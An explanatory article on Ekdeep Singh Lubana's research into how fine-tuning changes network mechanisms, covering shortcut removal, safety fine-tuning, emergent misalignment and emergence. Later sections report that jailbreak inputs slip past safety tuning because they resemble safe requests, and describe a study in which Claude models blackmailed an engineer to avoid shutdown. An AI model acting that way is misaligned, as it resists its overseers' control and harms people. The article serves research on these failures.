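# Ekdeep Singh Lubana on how fine-tuning and training change the mechanisms inside neural networks

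## Lubana's career and the first case: image classifiers that keep their shortcuts

Ekdeep Singh Lubana is a machine-learning researcher who studies what training builds inside neural networks and how much of it later training can change. Lubana received a PhD from the University of Michigan in 2024, then worked at Harvard University's Center for Brain Science, advised by Hidenori Tanaka and David Krueger. A Hugging Face profile, *Ekdeep Singh*, lists the current affiliation as Goodfire, an interpretability company, where Lubana now studies how networks arrange concepts internally. ML Anthology's *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh* lists 49 publications, nearly all co-authored. The early ones dealt with pruning (removing weights from a network), normalization (rescaling its internal signals to keep training stable) and catastrophic forgetting (losing old skills while learning new ones).

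Safety is a concern throughout Lubana's later work. The Future of Life Institute's biography, *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, describes the doctoral research as a study of points at which frameworks for regulating AI risk could fail. One is that capabilities can emerge suddenly, which could make earlier tests of a model worthless. Another is that current fixes applied after training cannot patch a model's vulnerabilities. Lubana also co-wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems.

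A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each input, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Pretraining is the first, long training run on broad data, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually at a much lower learning rate.

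Most fixes applied after training are some form of fine-tuning, so it matters whether fine-tuning removes an unwanted behavior or only hides it. This is hard to determine with ordinary data because nobody has a full list of the patterns in a million photographs that happen to predict the right label, so nobody can say for certain which ones a network uses. Lubana and various co-authors therefore train small models on data whose rules they wrote themselves. They can then delete one pattern, leave everything else alone, and see how the model's answers change. Small models also need little enough compute that they can be trained many times under different conditions. But a result about an artificial pattern in a small network can be extended to large commercial models only by inference.

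### Paths between networks

The earliest of the four cases concerns shortcuts. An image classifier can recognise a ship by its hull or by the water around it, and if every ship in the training data is at sea, both methods score equally well. The water is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in training but has no real connection to it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied where networks that use different cues lie relative to each other, and whether fine-tuning can switch a network from one cue to another. According to the paper's contribution note, Lubana led the definition of mechanisms and the theoretical analysis, wrote the first draft, and led the experiments jointly with Eric Bigelow.

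They use the loss landscape, in which each setting of a network's weights is a location and the loss there is the altitude. Training moves the network downhill to one of a great many low points, called minimizers. Around 2018, researchers found that paths of low loss often connect these minimizers, which they named mode connectivity.

The simplest path is a straight line. For two settings of the weights θ₁ and θ₂, it consists of the mixtures (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. Halfway along, every weight is the average of its two values. A loss barrier is a hill on this line. The usual measure, as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives it, is the largest excess of the loss over what simple averaging of the endpoints would predict:

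B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ in [0, 1] of { L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)] }

If B is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. However, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves a network to a different location in the landscape but leaves its function exactly the same. A straight line between the two copies may well cross a hill that reflects only the order of the neurons. Lubana and colleagues therefore also tested each line after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's activations as closely as possible.

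To define "mechanism", they assume that independent hidden variables, such as the object's shape and the background, generate each image. They then alter the image by changing one variable and keeping the rest fixed. If the loss, averaged over the values that variable can take, stays the same, the network is invariant to that variable. Two networks are mechanistically similar when they are invariant to exactly the same set of variables.

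This definition is based on behaviour. Two networks with quite different circuitry count as similar if their performance survives the same changes, so the result depends on which changes the experimenter tries. The definition still suits the practical problem, because anyone worried about a shortcut wants to know whether performance collapses when the shortcut is removed.

### Boxes in the corner of the picture

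In the main experiments, the researchers trained two common image-recognition architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a three-by-three-pixel box to a chosen share of the training images. The box's position depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from the box alone. Networks tend to learn easy patterns first, and a box is much easier to learn than the shape of an animal or a vehicle.

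The researchers found no barrier-free straight line between networks trained with boxes and networks trained without them, even after reordering the neurons. They did find a slightly curved path, which bends through a third setting of the weights that they trained for that purpose. Accuracy did not drop along this path on the kind of data used to find it, but it did drop on images with the box moved or removed, so the networks along the path differ in how they treat the box.

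Next the researchers took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) on images without any. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and kept responding to boxes much as before. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. The same happened, even at small learning rates, when every image in the original training had carried a correct box. Such a network had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so fine-tuning on box-free images had to build a new mechanism.

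A harder version of the test used only 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning, after pretraining on 47,500 images. The figures below are ResNet-18's percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, when 60% of the pretraining images had a box. For the last column, the researchers replaced each photograph with another but kept the box, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the box. A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% (chance) in the fourth.

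| Method | No box | Correct box | Box placed at random | Photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

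Ordinary fine-tuning has the best score in the first column, so someone who tested only on clean images would choose it. But a misplaced box lowers the same network's accuracy from 75.7% to 23.6%, and when the photograph and box disagree, the network's prediction follows the box 83.4% of the time. Clean images contain no boxes, so training on them doesn't penalise a wrong response to one. The two last-layer methods, which other groups had proposed for making networks more robust, also mostly fail here.

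The table omits results for a large learning rate, which Lubana and colleagues left out to save space. They report that it gave good invariance on the 2,500 images but often rather poor accuracy without the box. This is plausibly because large steps destroy what the network learned in pretraining, so it has to learn nearly everything from a tiny dataset. Training from scratch on the 2,500 images reached only 47.5%. The results for the large learning rate would still have been useful, since it is the one simple baseline known to change the mechanism.

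### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

The last row of the table is for the group's own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which deliberately pushes the network across a barrier. CBFT minimises L_CE + L_B + L_I/K, where K is the number of classes.

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, which keeps the network accurate.

L_B is the barrier term. At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the pretrained ones, with points near the middle more likely, and measures the loss there on images with boxes. The term is the absolute difference between that loss and a fixed target of 1. Minimising it creates a region of high loss between the new network and the old one. Without a target, the method could increase the loss on the line without limit.

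L_I is the invariance term. For each class, it averages the network's activations in the layer before the output, once over images with boxes and once over clean images, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages. Because it compares averages, it does not need both versions of the same photograph.

In the 60% condition, the result is close to ideal. Accuracy is 74.1% without the box and 73.4% with the box placed at random, and predictions agree with the box 8.75% of the time when the photograph is swapped. But the barrier term needs images with the cue, and the invariance term needs images both with and without it, so the engineer must already know what the shortcut is and be able to sort the data by it. This seriously limits the method's use for removing flaws nobody has noticed.

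The method is also less effective on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. With boxes on 90% of the pretraining images, CBFT scored 28.5% without the box and 23.2% with a random one. The network still followed the box in 46.0% of swapped photographs, where chance is about 1%, so it had not lost its shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate did worse, scoring 25.2% without the box and 9.8% with a random one, and following the box in 57.9% of swapped photographs.

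The researchers also removed the terms one at a time. In the 60% condition on CIFAR-10, CBFT without the barrier term still scored 69.3% with random boxes and followed the box in 24.4% of swapped photographs. Without the invariance term, it scored 68.8% and followed the box in 14.2%. Either term alone therefore brought most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, and the invariance term is unrelated to the geometry of the loss landscape. The barrier term mattered far more on CIFAR-100, where removing it raised agreement with the box on swapped photographs from 14.6% to 81.6%. On a third dataset, which used a picture of clothing as the cue, removing the invariance term sometimes led the network to avoid the answer the cue pointed to, so its mechanism had changed, but not to the desired one.

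### How much a barrier proves

CBFT is based on a general claim, which the paper labels Conjecture 1. It states that if no straight low-loss path joins two minimizers, even after allowing for symmetries such as the reordering of neurons, then their mechanisms must differ. This does not imply the converse, that a fine-tuned network has kept its old mechanism if no loss barrier separates it from the original network. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, did claim the converse in its abstract.

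The backward version is false in general. For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both always equal the correct answer y in the training data. The weights (1, 0) fit the data perfectly using only x₁, and the weights (0, 1) do so using only x₂. Every mixture (1 − t, t) outputs (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ = y, so the loss is zero all along the line between them. But scrambling x₂ makes the second model fail and leaves the first unaffected, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar even though there is no barrier between them.

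Lubana and colleagues concede the point in the 2023 paper but regard such cases as mainly theoretical because, they argue, gradient training tends to pick up all equally simple cues at once. In the example, training from zero weights would indeed end at (½, ½) and use both inputs. This is a reasonable defence for networks trained from scratch on the full data, but it only describes what training usually does. For the finding that ordinary fine-tuning keeps the shortcut, the direct measurements in the table are much better evidence than any inference from a missing barrier.

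The forward version has less proof than the paper suggests. Lubana and colleagues say they show it for a simplified network with one hidden layer, where each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU). They start by correctly observing that if the output stays constant along a straight line in weight space, no neuron can switch on or off for any training example along the way, because every switch would bend the output upward and nothing could bend it back. Linear connectivity thus requires corresponding neurons to fire on the same examples. They then argue that cues of different complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a network must draw, make neurons fire at different rates, so no reordering of the neurons can make them match.

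Mechanisms of different complexity therefore cannot be linearly connected, which is a restricted form of the backward claim. Conjecture 1 needs the opposite step, from equal invariances to matching neurons, and the paper's argument for this is weaker. It compares the share of neurons active in each network, but equal shares on every example do not guarantee a single reordering that works for all examples. The supporting experiment, on networks of 512 hidden neurons, is encouraging. Pairs that used the same cue could be joined by a straight line, in one case only after reordering their neurons, while pairs that used cues of different complexity could not.

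Barriers can also arise for reasons other than a difference in mechanism. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 9 and dividing the weights out of it by 9 leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the original and this copy, however, the neuron's contribution is about 2.8 times too large. Lubana and colleagues reply that gradient training seldom reaches such rescaled copies, and they corrected only for the reordering of neurons. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) gives more theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* presents experiments in which merged networks improved steadily as the originals grew wider, until they matched the originals without any reordering. The height of a barrier between narrow networks may therefore reflect their width as well as their mechanisms.

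Juneja and colleagues provide independent support for Conjecture 1 from language. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, they fine-tuned text classifiers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models fell into clusters, with straight low-loss paths between models in the same cluster and large loss barriers between clusters. The clusters behaved differently on specially written test sentences, and one treated each sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order. However, a correlation on a few tasks cannot establish that a barrier always means a different mechanism.

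Later work has not settled the matter. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) concludes that the common theoretical explanations do not account for mode connectivity and offers a preliminary new one based on how weight matrices change during training. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still call the link between barriers and mechanisms a conjecture and add that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

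### The disputed proof of Proposition 2

A separate dispute concerns curved paths. In Proposition 2 of their 2023 paper, Lubana and colleagues claim that a continuous low-loss path always joins two minimizers if there are enough surplus neurons, even if the minimizers share no mechanisms. They derive this from a theorem by Şimşek and others (2021) and call the required surplus mild, since it is only one extra neuron per layer.

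The objection is that this theorem assumes a network of the smallest sufficient size has only one minimizer, apart from reorderings of its neurons. If so, the theorem excludes rival mechanisms from the start, and one cannot use it to connect a network that relies on shapes with one that relies on backgrounds.

The paper also supports the claim with Quynh Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), which does cover it because the result holds for any training data with distinct examples. But the result requires far more than one neuron per layer. The first hidden layer must have at least two neurons for every training example, or 100,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the later layers must become steadily narrower. Lubana and colleagues mention the narrowing but not the required width of the first layer.

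Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, later reduced the requirement to one more neuron than the number of training examples. In networks with a single hidden layer, it cannot go lower without further assumptions. The proof of this limit swaps two neurons in a perfect solution, which flips the sign of a determinant. Any continuous path between the two versions must pass through a point where the determinant is zero and a perfect fit is impossible. Both theorems also assume fully connected layers and an activation function that always increases, which excludes ReLU because it is flat for negative inputs. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021), which Nguyen wrote with Bréchet and Mondelli, allows much narrower networks by considering only the solutions that gradient training tends to find.

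Proposition 2 therefore holds for some very wide networks, but its proof does not cover the ResNet-18 and VGG-13 models in the experiments. The evidence for those models is the curved paths that the researchers found by searching.

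## What ordinary and safety fine-tuning change inside language models

The image classifiers in the first case kept their shortcut because the fine-tuning data did not penalize it. The same problem arises in language models, because developers rely on fine-tuning to stop a model from doing things it learned in pretraining. A model that no longer does something may have lost the ability, or may have kept it and learned when not to use it.

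In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart. Lubana was one of three joint first authors. According to the contribution note, he conceived the project's direction and designed the artificial tasks with Samyak Jain, who led the experiments.

### Capabilities and wrappers

The paper divides each input x into an identifier, which tells the model what task to perform, and the data x_d to perform it on. A capability C is a function f_C of the data. A model M possesses C if, for every input with C's identifier, there is some layer l at which

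Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Read_l is a linear probe, a linear model trained to read the answer from the activations at layer l. Under this definition, a model can have a capability that none of its outputs show. This can also happen partway through pretraining. The definition covers only a limited set of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit into eight bits.

Fine-tuning may leave f_C in place and learn a function g on top of it, so that the model outputs g(f_C(x_d)). In that case, C is strongly relevant to the new task if the output is correct on everything the task could involve, and weakly relevant if it is correct only on the fine-tuning examples, which means the model has learned a spurious cue. When the researchers could trace g to a few neurons or layers late in the model, they called it a wrapper.

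### Counting letters

The models were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The researchers compiled some of them directly from a written program, so they knew what algorithm was inside. They trained others, with about 3 million weights, on strings of the letters a, b and c generated by a formal grammar (a set of explicit rules). In the main experiment, they pretrained the model on several tasks, including counting the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a.

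A model can solve such data by counting a and adding 1. This gives 4 for any string with 3 a's, which is right if the string has 4 b's but wrong if it has 7. Counting a is therefore only weakly relevant to counting b. To give the model a strongly relevant capability, the researchers raised the share of pretraining questions that asked for the count of b from 0.1% to 30%.

In the paper's 2023 preprint, a model pretrained with 0.1% of questions about b was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate. After fine-tuning with a perfect cue, it counted b correctly 100% of the time when the cue held and 1.9% of the time when it did not. Its accuracy at counting a fell from 99.9% to 15.9%. When the cue held in only 80% of the fine-tuning strings, the model learned to count b properly and scored 100% without the cue. A model that could already count b also came to depend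 on a perfect cue. Pretrained with 30% of questions about b, it counted b correctly 99.7% of the time before fine-tuning, but only 14.2% of the time afterwards on strings without the cue.

Judging by its outputs, the fine-tuned model had mostly lost the ability to count a. The researchers then estimated which neurons interfered most with its answers about a and deleted them by setting them to zero. In models fine-tuned at the small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a but reduced accuracy at counting b. Deleting so few neurons could hardly create a counting procedure, so the procedure must have survived fine-tuning, with those neurons altering its result.

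Linear probes could also still find the number of a's in most of the fine-tuned models. A model that counts a and adds 1 needs that number to answer, so this result is unsurprising for such a model. The runs without the cue are more informative because the model had no use for the number of a's, yet the probes could usually still read it. The probes did worse when the researchers combined the higher learning rate with few questions about b in pretraining.

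Reverse fine-tuning, a test the paper introduces, trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how fast the skill returns. The baseline is a model first trained to count b's and then to count a's. With a strongly relevant capability, the fine-tuned models recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. With a weakly relevant one, they took about 3,000 steps, against 4,500 for the baseline, which learned the task only at the higher learning rate. That difference is modest, so for weakly relevant capabilities the results of deleting neurons are better evidence than the speed of relearning. The researchers also tried to remove the skill deliberately by training the model to give the number of b's whenever it was asked for a's. Reverse fine-tuning brought the skill back about as quickly as before.

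These results depend on small training steps. The paper restricts "fine-tuning" to learning rates that are often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. In the compiled models, the researchers could see that the model still drew information from the letter a after fine-tuning at a small rate. At a higher rate and with no spurious cue, it began to draw information from b, so its computation had changed, though reverse fine-tuning could still restore the old counter. When the rate was ten times higher again, reverse fine-tuning did not restore it. Large steps also changed the mechanism in the image classifiers.

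### Stories without plot twists

Robert Kirk ran a more realistic test on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labelled with features such as "twist" or "bad ending". The models had 91 million weights and could write stories with whatever features the prompt requested. Kirk fine-tuned them in three ways to stop them writing twists. Filtering left out all stories with twists. Randomisation also gave stories without a twist the instruction to include one. Mix and match instead replaced the foreshadowing instruction with the twist instruction. Kirk then retrained each model on stories with twists, alongside a control pretrained on stories without them. The table gives the percentage of generated stories with a twist after different numbers of retraining steps, as measured by a classifier with 92% accuracy.

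| Fine-tuning method and learning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medium | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Randomisation, medium | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Mix and match, medium | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering, small | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Randomisation, small | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Mix and match, small | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| Control (no twists in pretraining) | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

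Several of these models had never stopped writing twists. Filtering removes twists from the data without penalising them, and 44% or 69% of the filtered models' stories still had one, so retraining had less to restore. The fairest comparison is between the randomised models and the control, which all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the randomised models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%.

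That difference may amount to only a few stories. All but one of the percentages in the table are rounded multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The loss is firmer evidence, because on stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

### What safety fine-tuning adds to the weights

Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests and still answer safe ones. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared three methods. Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model on the preferred response to each request, such as a refusal. Unlearning does the same and also raises the loss on the undesired response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the undesired one, using the model before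 safety training as the reference.

Their artificial data model a request as a task applied to an object. Whether a request is safe depends on the combination, since "design" is harmless with "cycle" but dangerous with "bomb", and a request for the history of bombs is harmless. In the data, a formal grammar generates each object as a string of symbols, and each task is a rule for replacing each symbol with another. The researchers labelled some combinations unsafe. They pretrained a small transformer on the strings and rules, trained it to follow instructions, and finally trained it to output a "null" symbol for unsafe combinations while still carrying out safe ones.

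They then examined the weights. Each block of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP. Let W be the weight matrix of its first layer before safety fine-tuning and W + ΔW the matrix afterwards. For an incoming vector a, the layer used to compute Wa and now computes Wa + ΔWa. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the added term into simple parts:

ΔWa = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

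Each part multiplies a's component along an input direction vᵢ by a strength σᵢ and writes the result along an output direction uᵢ.

The input directions determine which requests the change affects. Vectors from unsafe requests lined up with them much more than vectors from safe requests, for which the added term was close to zero. The output directions determine what the change adds, and they were nearly at right angles to any output W could produce. Unsafe requests therefore gain a component that the original matrix could not have produced. This separates the activations for safe and unsafe requests into two clusters, which are further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised safety fine-tuning.

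"Could not have produced" is slightly too strong, because the researchers ignored W's weakest directions, which account for 1% of its squared singular values. A near right angle is also less remarkable than it sounds, because this layer of minGPT, the small model they used, has four times as many outputs as inputs. W can therefore reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside W's reach. The useful comparison is with a model given further ordinary instruction training, whose changes lay much less outside W's reach.

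Safety fine-tuning also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. A cluster's covariance matrix describes how far it spreads in each direction. For unsafe inputs, the largest singular value of this matrix grew to nearly 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe inputs, so the unsafe activations varied mostly along a single direction.

To check these findings on real models, Jain, Lubana and colleagues ran 500 safe and unsafe instructions through Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and their chat versions. They found similar clusters, especially in the deeper layers. However, Meta trained the chat versions to hold conversations as well as to refuse unsafe instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

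The best causal evidence comes from scaling the weight change up or down. The researchers set the weights to W + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the safety-tuned one. The clusters moved apart as α increased. With α above 1, the model given supervised safety fine-tuning became substantially better at resisting jailbreaks and performed as well as before on safe inputs. Inputs that evade refusal have activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW hardly affects them. The model's answers to these inputs also show that it still has the ability that safety fine-tuning was supposed to control.

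### Evidence from larger models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) provided early support for the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses mechanisms a model already has, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of objects in boxes and asked what was in a particular box. They traced its answers to a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%, and the same 72 heads on their own recovered at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance.

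This figure overstates how complete the old circuit is, because the original model was already at 66%. The 72 heads reached 72% or 73% in the fine-tuned models, which accounts for less than half of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the old one. Fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism and added to it.

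Later studies have looked at narrow fine-tuning, which uses data on a single topic or of a single type. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made it produce text like its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could see these results and ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask fifty questions but couldn't see the results.

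The traces that Minder and colleagues found are present whatever the input, whereas a wrapper in the counting models, or the added term in safety fine-tuning, mainly affects certain inputs. They attribute the traces to overfitting: if every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by always representing baking. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, and broad chat training left few or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for ordinary ones. The warning also applies to the counting models, which Jain, Kirk and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on a single task.

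Narrow fine-tuning can affect behaviour broadly too. Models trained on bad medical advice, for example, sometimes become hostile or unethical on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. In an earlier post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they trained models to give bad advice only on medicine by penalising changes in behaviour elsewhere. Some of these models differed from the original by only a rank-1 adapter, the simplest possible change to a weight matrix. A small, localised change to the weights can still have broad effects on behaviour.

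These effects may depend on what the model had already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers found that most of this effect came from differences in response length. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

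Small edits can also do wide damage. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, including Lubana as a joint supervisor, trained a transformer on facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, then changed single facts with a standard editing method. Moving an entity's neighbour by one place lowered accuracy on facts the method was supposed to preserve by about 2 percentage points. Moving it by two places lowered accuracy by about 67 points, as the ring-shaped arrangement of the activations broke up. Editing the order of the months in Llama 3 8B caused the same kind of distortion and made the model's general reasoning worse.

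Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how far alignment training generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tested models in fictional dilemmas where the models could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

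Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on the larger set, using 1/28 as much data, and gave better results in a broader audit. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

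Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the original misbehaviour to gaps in safety training, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. This fits the finding that safety fine-tuning acts mainly on inputs the model recognises as unsafe. The success of the advice data shows that developers can make safety training affect behaviour in more situations by choosing different data. These tests measured only behaviour, so they cannot show whether the old tendency is gone or suppressed.

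What a model learns before fine-tuning also affects the result of fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.

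## Why abilities appear suddenly during training

A model gains the abilities that fine-tuning later adjusts during pretraining, but it doesn't gain them at an even pace. Its average loss usually falls smoothly, while its score on a particular task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Researchers call this emergence, a term they also use for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack.

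In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) argue that the word has come to cover several different things because nobody had defined it. Lubana and Kyogo Kawaguchi, who works on the physics of living matter, contributed equally. They call a capability emergent, as data, computing power or model size grows, if three conditions hold:

- Performance on a task that needs the capability improves discontinuously.
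- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The model learns a regularity in the data, and progress in the capability coincides with learning it.

They define "regularity" only informally, as anything that makes other tasks easier once the model has learned it, such as the grammar of a language. The idea comes from physics. When a liquid freezes, its particles settle into a lattice, and many of its properties change together. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a number that measures how far the new structure has formed. Doing the same for a neural network requires data whose regularities are fully known.

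### Grammar first, then meaning

The researchers therefore invented a language in which a formal grammar produces sentence skeletons, such as "adjective, subject, verb, preposition, object". A second set of rules determines which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided evenly among ten classes that have no properties in common. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training data pair each entity with only 15% of its valid properties. To learn that the other pairs are valid, the model has to work out the classes.

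A small transformer received new sentences at every training step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. In 80% of the examples, it had to write any valid sentence (free generation). In 10%, it had to put shuffled words back in order (unscrambling), and in the other 10%, it had to write a sentence containing given words (conditional generation).

The model learned the grammar first, in about 100 steps. It then put more individual words in the right place when unscrambling, but still did poorly on whole sentences. At about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, it went from almost never choosing a subject, verb and object that fitted together to almost always doing so. The loss on all three tasks fell, and unscrambling and conditional generation improved sharply soon afterwards. Most of this gain came from sentences in which one entity acts on another.

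Descriptions such as "the man is tall" took much longer to learn. Until about 10,000 steps, the model gave entities a valid descriptive property only slightly more than 10% of the time, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The score then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching 30–35%, and scores on the other two tasks began rising after a short delay. This looks more like a bend in the curve than a jump, so "discontinuously" describes it poorly. An earlier version of the paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), required only "nonlinear" improvement, which fits better.

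Lubana and colleagues conclude that the model was inferring pairs it had never seen, because they estimate that memory alone could explain a score of only 15–20%. But their estimate applies to a test in which the examiner chooses the pair. In free generation, the model produces its own pairs, so it could score much higher by using only those it had memorized. The 2024 version contains better evidence. The trained model assigned almost as much probability to sentences with any valid pair, most of which never occurred in training, as to sentences with familiar pairs. It assigned much less to sentences that mixed classes.

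### Percolation

To explain the timing, the researchers represent each entity and property in a class as a dot, and link an entity to a property when the two appear together in a training sentence. Suppose the model has been trained on sentences in which a woman eats, a student eats and a student jumps. A chain of links then runs from "woman" through "eat" and "student" to "jump", so the model could infer that a woman can jump. The classes share no properties, so a chain never leads into the wrong class.

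Early in training there are few links, and the dots form many small clusters. Percolation theory describes how such clusters merge as random links accumulate. Let a class have n entities and m properties, and let each possible link be present with probability p. An entity then leads to about mp properties, and each of those leads to about np other entities. Two steps along the chain therefore multiply the number of entities reached by about nmp². If this is below 1, chains soon die out. If it is above 1, they can keep growing until one cluster contains a sizeable share of the dots. The threshold is therefore

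p_c = 1/√(nm)

With nm possible pairs, this is about √(nm) links. In the experiment, a class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, or 162,000 pairs. The large cluster starts to form at about 402 links, or 0.25% of the pairs. The paper's more exact formula for the share of pairs, 1/√((n − 1)(m − 1)), gives 405 links. The result barely changes if only 15% of the pairs are available, since 405 links are then 1.7% of those 24,300 pairs.

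Just above the threshold, the large cluster grows continuously from nothing, which matches the bend in the model's descriptive score. At 805 links, twice the threshold, it contains about 96% of the entities but only 35% of the properties, because most properties still have no links.

### How well the theory fits

If the model sees new pairs at a steady rate, the time needed to reach the threshold should grow with the square root of the number of properties. The researchers varied that number from 14,800 to 38,800, so the transition should take about 1.6 times as long to appear with the most properties as with the fewest. When they divided the number of steps by the square root of the number of properties, the bends in the free-generation curves lined up. The same scaling also fit the results when they doubled the number of entities. As expected, the number of descriptive properties did not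 affect how long the model took to learn the grammar and the rules for verbs.

The amount of training needed before the model could unscramble descriptive sentences grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, rather than with the square root. Over the same range, it increased by a factor of about 4.2. In the 2024 version, the exponent rose to about 2 with 1,800 entities. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain these exponents, though they suspect that the model also needs time to learn a procedure for unscrambling. The theory therefore predicts when the model starts to learn the classes, but not when it can use them in a harder task.

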